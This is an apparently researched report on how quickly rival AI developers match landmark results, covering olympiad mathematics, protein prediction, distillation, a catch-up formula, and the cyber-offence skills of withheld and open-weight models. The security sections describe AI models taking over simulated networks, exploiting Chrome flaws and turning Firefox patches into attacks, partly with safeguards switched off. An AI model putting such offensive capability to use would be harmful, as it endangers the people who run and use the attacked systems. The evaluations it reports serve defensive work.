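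Nvidia adopted the approach for the 2026 olympiad. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, explain how they gave two versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra extra training in proofs and used them alongside the standard version. The search for each problem went as follows:

1. The three models wrote 384 proofs, following eight different instructions about how to approach the problem.
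2. The two specially trained models judged each proof 16 times, eight times each. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks.
3. If it accepted none, it sent up to 16 of the best proofs back to the models with the judges' criticisms, and the models wrote 192 revisions.
4. It repeated this for at most eight rounds in total, and then a larger panel of judgments chose the final answer.

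Official IMO graders gave the system 30 points, one more than gold required. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own judges had estimated about 32 points, and a separate panel of models made the same mistake about the same two problems, which suggests that different models tend to make some of the same errors. The whole run used about 4,800 GPU-hours.

Nvidia relied openly on DeepSeek's work. It took most of its reward design from DeepSeekMath-V2 and used a later DeepSeek model to generate the training examples, of which about 415,000 remained after filtering. Distilling an open-weight model does not require fraudulent accounts. Nvidia also released its own models, training data and code.

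### Who marked the perfect scores of 2026

Two Chinese companies did better than Nvidia. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the owner of the social network RedNote, both announced perfect scores of 42 in July 2026. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that only seven of the 666 students got full marks. Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to answer within a set time.

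Xiaohongshu said the IMO's organisers marked its solutions and that the rules prohibited human help. *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), Huawei publicity carried by 中华网, quotes Dolinar congratulating the company on its 42 points. The marking therefore appears to have been official in both cases, although the public evidence comes through the companies.

The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores of 42 points for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the startup Axiom Math. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), AI agents based on Claude marked those solutions, so a version of Anthropic's own model judged Anthropic's entry. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful test, in which one model wrote each proof, a different model audited it, and three former medallists reviewed the audits.

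| System | Type | Score on the 2026 problems | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Celia | agent built for the contest | 42 | IMO, according to Huawei |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | language model | 42 | IMO, according to Xiaohongshu |
| Nvidia's system | language models, two with extra training in proofs | 30 | official IMO graders |
| Claude Fable 5 | general model | 42 | AI audits reviewed by medallists |
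| GLM-5.2 with AutoFyn | general open-weight model with added software | 32 | AI audits reviewed by medallists |

With its developer's own software for coding agents, GLM-5.2 scored 20.7, a bronze by the medal boundaries in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). AutoFyn, a program that manages a model's work on long tasks, raised it to gold. But the extra software had limits, as the weaker models in the test never solved the third problem in 18 attempts.

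The olympiad can no longer show which of the best systems is ahead, because several have full marks or claim them.

### Why general models passed AlphaProof

A general model can be trained on most of the mathematics that people have written down, whereas far less exists in Lean, the formal language AlphaProof uses. It also doesn't need anyone to translate the question into Lean. Combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arranging things, can be particularly awkward to state formally, and AlphaProof failed on both of those set at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

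Developers also had a commercial reason to work on general models, because they can spread the cost over customers in many industries, while few people would pay for a system that only solves olympiad problems. A better method for training models to reason can also improve their programming and science, so OpenAI and Google had reasons to develop one apart from the IMO.

Google prepared its 2025 model for the IMO by giving it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general advice on tackling IMO questions. Claude Fable 5 is better evidence that a general model can overtake a specialist without its developer targeting the specialist's field. Anthropic sells it for all kinds of work, and it solved all six IMO problems in 2026. Even so, mathematics is a standard part of training for such models, because a program can easily check many of the answers.

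Huawei's entry shows that specialised systems still ranked among the best. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) describes a contest agent that translated problems into formal statements and could call algebra and geometry programs. The article describes the agent as combining a general model with single-purpose software. Such a system is specialised in use, but much of its ability comes from the general model.

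Adapting a system to one contest doesn't always improve its score much. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that an adapted system scored 535.4 points at the 2026 informatics olympiad, against 498.3 for the best student. A standard version without the adaptations averaged 521.7 over five later runs, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The adapted system's score came from a single run and falls within that range, so it can't show that the adaptations helped.

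### Where specialists keep their lead

No general model is publicly known to predict protein structures as accurately as AlphaFold 3 or its open rivals. A predictor has to produce exact positions for thousands of atoms. Ordinary text contains very little of this information, and specialised networks have features designed to produce it. Developers have improved these specialised systems by borrowing methods from general AI, such as ESMFold's language model and AlphaFold 3's way of turning noise into a structure.

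Competition among specialised systems has depended on public data and tests. University groups and startups could train on the same archive as DeepMind and test their models on the same proteins, so they didn't need a model that could do anything besides predict protein structure. This competition limits how long one system can hold a public lead, but it has less effect on a company that keeps its methods and data private, as Isomorphic Labs does.

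Chess engines are also still far ahead of general models, even though chess games can be recorded fully as text and a computer can easily check who won. Stockfish relies on a very fast search, which a large language model can't match by writing out its reasoning. So being able to put a task into words and check the results doesn't guarantee that general models will catch up with specialists. They seem most likely to overtake a specialist when the task uses skills their developers already train for and doesn't depend on very fast calculation or unusual data.

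Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026) reports its developers' claim that TongGeometry, a specialised Chinese system, beat its US competitors on olympiad geometry in less than half the time and with simpler hardware. General models can now solve such problems too, but a small specialised program may still be cheaper for anyone who needs to solve thousands of them.

A general model with access to a computer can also run a specialised system. If someone asks it for a protein's structure, it can pass the sequence to Boltz-2 and explain the result. The user may need access only to the general model, but the accuracy of the answer depends on the specialised system.

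## Computer security and models withheld from the public

Isomorphic Labs does not let outsiders test IsoDDE, so the evidence for its lead in protein structure comes only from the company. Anthropic also withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public in April 2026, but let a government institute test it. The institute later tested rival models, and its results help show whether withholding a model stops rivals from catching up.

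Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos so that people who defend computer systems would have a head start. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic estimated that another developer would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar security skills.

### Mythos and GPT-5.5

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the security skills of AI models since 2023. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the test, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next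 best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network has no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Finishing the test therefore shows that a model can take over a small, poorly defended network once it has gained access. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. On 30 April AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same test in 2 of 10 attempts, which makes the catch-up time 23 days. But Anthropic first used Mythos internally on 24 February, according to its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Counted from that date, the catch-up time was 65 days, still well short of Anthropic's lowest estimate of six months.

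In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 finished one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos finished it in 6 of 10. That difference could easily be luck, because two equally good models with nine successes between them would split them at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. But the newer Mythos also finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI had matched the April version of Mythos, while Anthropic had probably moved ahead again without announcing a new model.

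AISI's shorter tasks did not distinguish the two models, because both solved nearly all of the hardest ones. Mythos solved the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and also on the sixth when AISI let it use more tokens.

### Why limited access didn't delay OpenAI

Restricting a model can stop competitors from studying it closely or training on its answers, but OpenAI had little time to do either. Developers spend months training and testing a large model, so OpenAI had almost certainly done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos. Like the gap between the poker programs DeepStack and Libratus, the three-week gap is the time between the ends of two long projects.

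OpenAI also didn't need to target Mythos specifically. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that security skills increasingly come as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. Leading developers pursue those improvements anyway, because customers pay for them. Anthropic could withhold Mythos, but its competitors were already working on the abilities that made the model good at security.

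AISI's trend supports this explanation. In February it estimated that the length of security task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model six months behind the leader can handle tasks only about two-fifths as long, and a model 18 months behind only a fourteenth as long. Anthropic's forecast therefore implied a large difference in skill. Mythos did rise well above the trend, as Anthropic had assumed, but so did GPT-5.5 in the same month.

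The restrictions did affect who could use these skills. Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available. Axios reported that OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version and gave less restricted versions only to vetted defenders. The public could therefore use GPT-5.5, but not for everything that AISI had tested. Even so, the defenders' head start now depended on the safeguards of two companies instead of one.

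The White House urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Axios cites. Meanwhile, OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state governments and US allies sign up for its own programme.

### Open-weight followers

Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) treats open models' lag behind the frontier as time for defenders to prepare.

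AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest eight need at least ten years' experience. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, by then almost seven months old. AISI concluded that the two Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models it had tested in 2025.

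That range understates DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. Its lag on that test was therefore more than seven months. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few networks. A model may also get stuck on a network because it plans badly over a long task, even if it has the security skills for the next step.

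AISI warns that these results cover only computer security and don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. GLM-5.2's lag behind Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 also can't show how long an open model needs to match one that only about 40 organisations can use. Both Opus models were on general sale, so other developers could study them and train on their answers.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, gives a first indication of how quickly rivals catch up. AISI tested K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

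| Model | Released or announced | Average steps out of 32 | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

If one completed attempt counts as catching up, open-weight models caught up in 100 days. But by average progress, K3 was only about level with Opus 4.6, which was five months older, and well short of Mythos. The average is the better guide because a single lucky attempt can decide the other measure. A model with a 5% chance of finishing each attempt has a 40% chance of finishing at least one of ten. By August, the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Four publicly released closed models had finished the test, though the testers had switched off the models' safeguards.

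K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that uses 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of about 76% for the leading US models. The US models achieved the most serious kind of attack on about 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none.

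These results were much weaker than K3's general scores, which had put it within three points of Claude Fable 5. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic block some security requests, so a developer that trains on their models' answers would get few examples of advanced security work. If so, restrictions slow followers that rely on distillation, even though they didn't slow OpenAI. But Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on security, and the scores are compatible with either explanation.

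In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the computer security version of its index (Cyber ECI), lagged by six to seven months. AISI had used different tests on different models in July, so comparing the two results doesn't show that open models had fallen further behind. It's also unclear how long Mythos stayed ahead of them. Counting back from mid-October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, so GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos or only the models before it.

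The Cyber ECI lag is two to three months longer than Epoch AI's estimate for general ability in early 2026. The two figures also cover different months, so the difference may not mean that open models always take longer to catch up in security.

A model that is six months behind can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. Open models can also be much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

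Moonshot says it removed training material on cyberattacks from the open version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI and CAISI tested the older K3, so their results can't show what effect the removal had. To measure it, someone would have to run the original and open versions on the same security tests. If security skill comes largely from general programming ability, as AISI believes, the removal may have made only a modest difference. People who download the weights can also train the model further.

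### Weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic and OpenAI have also withheld some of what their models discovered. In late 2026 this caused confusion about several findings in cryptography, the mathematics used to keep data secret and prove who sent it.

| Announcement | Subject | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and AES, a common encryption standard | published papers, and an attack that anyone can run |
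| Anthropic, 30 November 2026 | encryption that uses lattices | four papers with computer-checked proofs |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 5 December 2026 | some of the cryptography that protects the internet | no technical details |

The July findings came from work with Mythos. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how one of the company's researchers used the model to develop a much faster attack on HAWK. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that such a result is very easy to check. The attack breaks a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours, so anyone can test it by running the code. The AES result is a subtler speed-up and is harder to verify. Models are much better at producing results that only look real than real ones, according to the blog.

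The November papers concern *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards use them to resist quantum computers, which may one day break older methods. An internal research version of Claude found the results. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack two of these standards, while the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. A panel of outside cryptographers who saw the work before publication estimated that the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations even against the standards' lowest security levels, which makes it useless in practice.

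Anthropic published proofs in Lean with the papers. Lean confirms that each proof establishes a formal statement of the result, but only AI models have checked that these statements match the papers. Martin reports that no independent mathematician had yet checked the proofs.

The third announcement, a joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic, is the most relevant to rival systems. The companies said that researchers at each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

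### What separate discovery says about the internal frontier

If the companies' account is right, at least two developers had unreleased models that could help find serious weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Neither company was alone in having this ability for long, even though the other could not have copied it from a public release. The two companies' unreleased models may therefore be about as close in ability as their public ones.

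"In recent months" is too vague to give a catch-up time, however. If both discoveries fell at random within the same six months, they would be two months apart on average, but the real gap could be anything from a few days to almost six months. The sample is also biased, because the statement covers only companies that had already found something. A developer that needs another year would be missing, just as unmatched landmark results are missing from an early average of catch-up times.

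It is also unclear from the statement whether the companies found the same weakness. One might have found a minor flaw and the other a serious one. How much the researchers contributed is also unknown. A skilled cryptographer with a slightly weaker model might do better than a less skilled one with the best model, and then the findings would be weak evidence of which company's model was ahead. Anthropic's July papers may also have encouraged OpenAI to test its models on cryptography, in which case the two efforts were not entirely independent.

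Some people outside the companies have seen more. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare said he had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal", according to The Straits Times' *'Do not ignore this'*. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. It also quotes a joint statement by the NSA and two other US bodies that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true if the danger is some years off or affects only some systems. The briefings make it likely that the findings are real, but they don't let anyone else judge how serious the findings are or which company was first.

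OpenAI and Anthropic have a good reason for this secrecy, since publishing the methods could help attackers before organisations have replaced the affected encryption. The companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. Once the details are less dangerous, they could publish the discovery dates and the names of the models so that outsiders could calculate how far apart the two companies were.

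Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two separate discoveries within months support her argument. Other developers also now know from the public warnings that AI models can find such weaknesses. This may speed up their work, as the publicity about GPT-3 probably did.

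## Why some rivals came quickly and others did not

Catch-up times in the cases so far range from about three weeks to more than five years, and two landmark results have no known public rival. The table lists the cases from quickest to slowest. A question mark means the time depends on a disputed rival or test.

| Landmark result | First rival | Catch-up time | What the leader had published | Computing needed | Reward for matching |
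|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, computer security | GPT-5.5 | 23 days | test results | undisclosed | customers |
| DeepStack, two-player poker | Libratus | 24 days (3½ years against specialists?) | method | over a million core hours | scientific credit |
| AlphaFold 3, protein structure | Chai-1 | 4 months (20 on an outside test?) | detailed method, no code | within a startup's reach | drug companies as customers |
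| o1-preview, reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | 4 months (8½ on other tests?) | general idea | perhaps 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | customers |
| GPT-4, language | Claude 3 Opus | 12 months | almost nothing | undisclosed | customers |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, olympiad mathematics | OpenAI's 2025 model | 12 months? | outline | undisclosed | better models to sell |
| AlphaGo, Go | Fine Art or ELF OpenGo | 12 or 25 months? | method, no code | 2,000 GPUs for ELF OpenGo | publicity and credit |
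| AlphaZero, chess | Leela | 13 months | method, with gaps | 5,000 TPUs to generate games | tournament titles |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | TStarBot-X | 13 months? | method | large, though less for the rival | credit |
| GPT-3, language | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | 14–15 months? | design and settings | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations | customers |
| AlphaFold 2, protein structure | OpenFold | 19 months | method, code and weights after 7½ months | 44 GPUs for OpenFold | small, as AlphaFold 2 was free |
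| Cicero, Diplomacy | Richelieu, in planning only | under 2½ years? | method, code and weights | unknown | credit |
| Deep Blue, chess | Deep Fritz | 5½–9½ years? | search method already common | 480 special chips | publicity |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | none known | – | method | 150 petaflop/s-days to retrain | small |
| Pluribus, six-player poker | none known | – | outline | about $144 | mostly for secret use |

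Cost explains little of this order. Pluribus was the cheapest system in the table and has no public rival, while companies with very large budgets matched GPT-4 within a year. Openness also explains little, since Meta released Cicero's code and weights and Anthropic withheld Mythos.

The commercial reward for catching up fits the pattern better. In the six cases where matching the leader could bring in paying customers, a rival arrived within 15 months by the shorter measures. Of the other nine leaders, only DeepStack had a rival in less than a year. But in five of those six cases the rival was a language model, and investment in language models has grown enormously since 2020, so the effect of reward can't be separated from the effect of investment using the table alone.

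### What followers learn from the leader

A landmark result shows that something is possible, which may persuade other developers to put more people and money into it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon broke too. The best example is o1, which several developers followed within months with their own reasoning models, some trained with several times less computing. OpenAI Five is a good counterexample, since no well-known rival has followed it.

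Published methods helped AlphaFold 3's rivals, who all worked from DeepMind's paper. But GPT-4 had a rival sooner than GPT-3 did, even though OpenAI published GPT-3's design and almost nothing about GPT-4. By 2023 more companies had the money and experience to build large language models, which probably mattered more than any one paper.

A follower that knows the leader's methods still has work to do. Epoch AI points out that even a company that learned everything about a new model on release day might need three months for its own training run, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They would need far fewer experiments if they could simply copy the leaders' methods. Leaders also read their followers' papers, so publication helps both.

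Sometimes several teams are close to a result before anyone announces it because they have built on the same earlier research, as the developers of DeepStack and Libratus had. But shared research does not always lead to a quick rival. Google's researchers had invented the Transformer, the type of network GPT-3 uses, but the company still needed 18 months to finish a better model than GPT-3.

### Staff and distillation

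Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which was the first company to overtake GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Noam Brown worked on Libratus at Carnegie Mellon and then, at Facebook, on ReBeL, which matched Libratus.

But researchers also move towards the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek earn after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. DeepSeek was still among the first to follow o1, which suggests that the movement of staff did not decide who caught up.

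Distillation can save a great deal of computing. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early example called DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% as much computing to train. Followers may not need much data either. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires about 4 billion tokens, and thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

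The savings shrink when the copy is much smaller than the original. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 came fairly close to R1 on the AIME mathematics test, but the 7-billion-parameter version solved only 55.5% of the problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a good part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, but not all of it.

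Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that American companies want Washington to regulate distillation, so they evidently think it matters. Because they would also benefit commercially from such rules, their lobbying is weak evidence of how much rivals gain from distillation.

Some rivals, including GPT-5.5, arrived too soon for distillation to be the reason. In February 2026, Zhipu AI released GLM-5 within a week of Claude Opus 4.6. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that many people on social media called GLM-5 a cut-price Opus, and that nobody has suggested it borrowed from Opus. It is unclear whether GLM-5 matched Opus 4.6, because the AI Security Institute's comparison used the later GLM-5.2.

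### Rewards for coming second

A developer can earn money with a model slightly worse than the leader's, so Chinese developers have a good reason to follow the leaders closely even if they never overtake them. Most office work doesn't need the best model, and many businesses prefer a cheaper one. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places for weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems. OpenRouter's rankings probably overstate the trend, because most Claude users don't reach it that way, as Epoch AI cautions.

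Leela's volunteers were not working for profit, but they caught up with AlphaZero in 13 months. They wanted a strong free chess program, and they wanted to win tournaments. In poker, the owner of a strong program makes money by keeping it secret, which may be why rivals are missing from the record.

### Do newcomers displace the first leader?

*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) studied about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks and grouped the researchers and institutions behind them into communities. It found that communities that mixed different kinds of institution and kept working on a benchmark were more likely to improve the record.

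This favours persistent groups over newcomers, but it doesn't show how often the first record holder permanently loses the record. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also warn against extending their results beyond the popular benchmarks they chose. Their study was done before a few companies began spending billions on general models.

The cases in the table also suggest that newcomers can match old results, as the startup Chai Discovery did with AlphaFold 3, but seldom stay ahead. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set records on the ECI since GPT-4, and OpenAI regained the lead each time it lost it before June 2026. Anthropic has been the most successful newcomer, though it was not completely new. In chess, Stockfish lost its title to Leela and later regained it.

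### How long does a tenfold disadvantage last?

Cheaper computing helped Meta copy GPT-3 at a fraction of the original cost, but it didn't help rivals match Pluribus, because doing so was already cheap. Where computing is the main obstacle, a simple formula gives a rough estimate of how long rivals will take to catch up.

Suppose the leader trains a system with *C* operations. Better algorithms and training data reduce the computing needed for the same result by a factor *g* each year, so after *t* years a follower needs only *C*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>. If the follower has *C*/*k* operations to spend, it catches up when *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *k*, which gives

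delay = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

With a tenth of the leader's computing (*k* = 10) and a threefold improvement each year (*g* = 3), the delay is 2.30 / 1.10 = 2.1 years, or about 25 months. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together.

Nobody knows *g* at all precisely. The main estimates come from Epoch AI and from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. They include those in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

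| Estimate | What it covers | *g* | Delay if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | leading models, without distilled ones | 6 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | all training | 10 | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | all models with usable data, 2023–2025 | 16 | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | the same models | 60 | 7 months |

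The highest estimate of *g* is 20 times the lowest, but the longest delay is less than four times the shortest, because the formula uses the logarithm of *g*. The difference between a seven-month lead and a two-year lead would still matter a lot to a company or a government.

### Why the estimates of *g* disagree

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's capability equals *s* × ln(computing) + *b*, where *s* is the benefit of extra computing and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *s*, they compared large and small models that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

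The result depends heavily on *s*, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only three families of four models each. Used separately, the families give yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20. With the margins of error, the range is 1 to 50.

MIRI used a more direct method. It set several score thresholds on an older version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each threshold, it identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then measured how fast the required compute fell. The median rate across thresholds was 16. The average, weighted by how much the author trusted each threshold, was 57, which MIRI rounds to 60.

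That average depends heavily on one threshold, a score of 45, where the computing needed appeared to fall by a factor of 30,000 a year. Leaving that threshold out and keeping the other weights lowers the average from 57 to about 25. Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less computing. Algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week, so xAI had probably used much more computing than it needed.

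A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were driving the results. The author removed both models and got an average of 44× per year, with the median unchanged at 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection. The median is the safer figure. MIRI expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

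The two groups also disagree about distillation. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because part of the computing behind them went into the larger model whose outputs they were trained on. MIRI includes them because followers can use existing models to train new ones. MIRI's choice is the right one for estimating catch-up times, as long as followers have access to the outputs of the leaders' models. If leaders keep their best models to themselves, *g* will be lower for everyone else.

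Several estimates are close to 3, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they measure different things. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the cost of running models. The price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and about threefold after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. That threefold figure can't confirm an estimate of how fast training is getting cheaper.

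Epoch AI reviewed most of these figures and settled on an estimate of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The review's author was scathing about the evidence, despite having worked on some of the estimates. Researchers have not narrowed the range much since, and in August 2026 *The Closing Window* still cited figures from 3 to 60.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds the follower's computing power constant, but followers usually buy more every year. If their computing power grows by a factor of *h* a year, the delay becomes ln *k* / ln(*gh*) years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a growth factor of 4.1 a year for notable models. With *h* = 4.1 and *k* = 10, the delay falls from 25 to 11 months for *g* = 3, and from 10 to under 7 months for *g* = 16.

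The revised formula fits the record of Chinese developers fairly well. According to Epoch AI, their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. If they had a tenth of the computing, a seven-month delay requires *gh* to be about 52. Dividing by an *h* of 4.1 gives a *g* of about 13, between Epoch AI's best guess and MIRI's median. But the tenfold gap is based on the spending of a few companies in one year, and export controls may have kept the growth of Chinese computing below 4.1, so the fit could be partly luck.

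The formula can fail badly for single models. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and, very speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, so with constant computing, *g* would have to be over 600. A better explanation is that DeepSeek had found a way to train a model to reason with little computing, and that OpenAI had not needed all the computing it used. The formula fails in the other direction for OPT-175B. Meta used about as much computing as OpenAI had, so the formula predicts no delay, but the actual delay was almost two years.

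The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same share of computing for everybody, but some improvements help more at a larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network for text. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would benefit less from such a change and would need longer to catch up than the formula implies. How much longer is unclear, because the experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> operations and leading models use millions of times more.

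Small developers may also depend on large ones for the improvements themselves. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that, historically, developers needed a lot of computing power to develop and test the most important advances. A developer that is behind can then benefit from these advances only after one with more computing power has found them and let others learn of them.

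The formula is too pessimistic about followers because it omits improvements made after the first long phase of training. Companies now make many of these, for example by using more reinforcement learning or giving models more time to reason. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that this lets competitors adapt a model they already have instead of training a new one from scratch.

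### Which cases are missing

The table probably makes rivals look more common and quicker to appear than they are across AI as a whole, because it includes only famous results, which attract rivals. Many other results get little attention. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) covers 1,688 benchmarks and reports that many had never come into wide use.

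Most failed attempts are missing too, because developers seldom publish them. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recommend paying more attention to results below the record, which they call an important part of the activity.

Developers also have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a match. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how comparisons between models have moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where developers highlight the benchmarks they have selected. A rival that is slightly worse than the leader might have a 20% chance of beating it on any one test. Over ten independent tests, it would have an 89% chance of winning at least one, which its developer could then put in the headline.

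Outside analysts, such as Cloutier and colleagues, also choose their tests afterwards. Different tests could have given different dates. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that a model can catch up in programming and still be behind in other fields.

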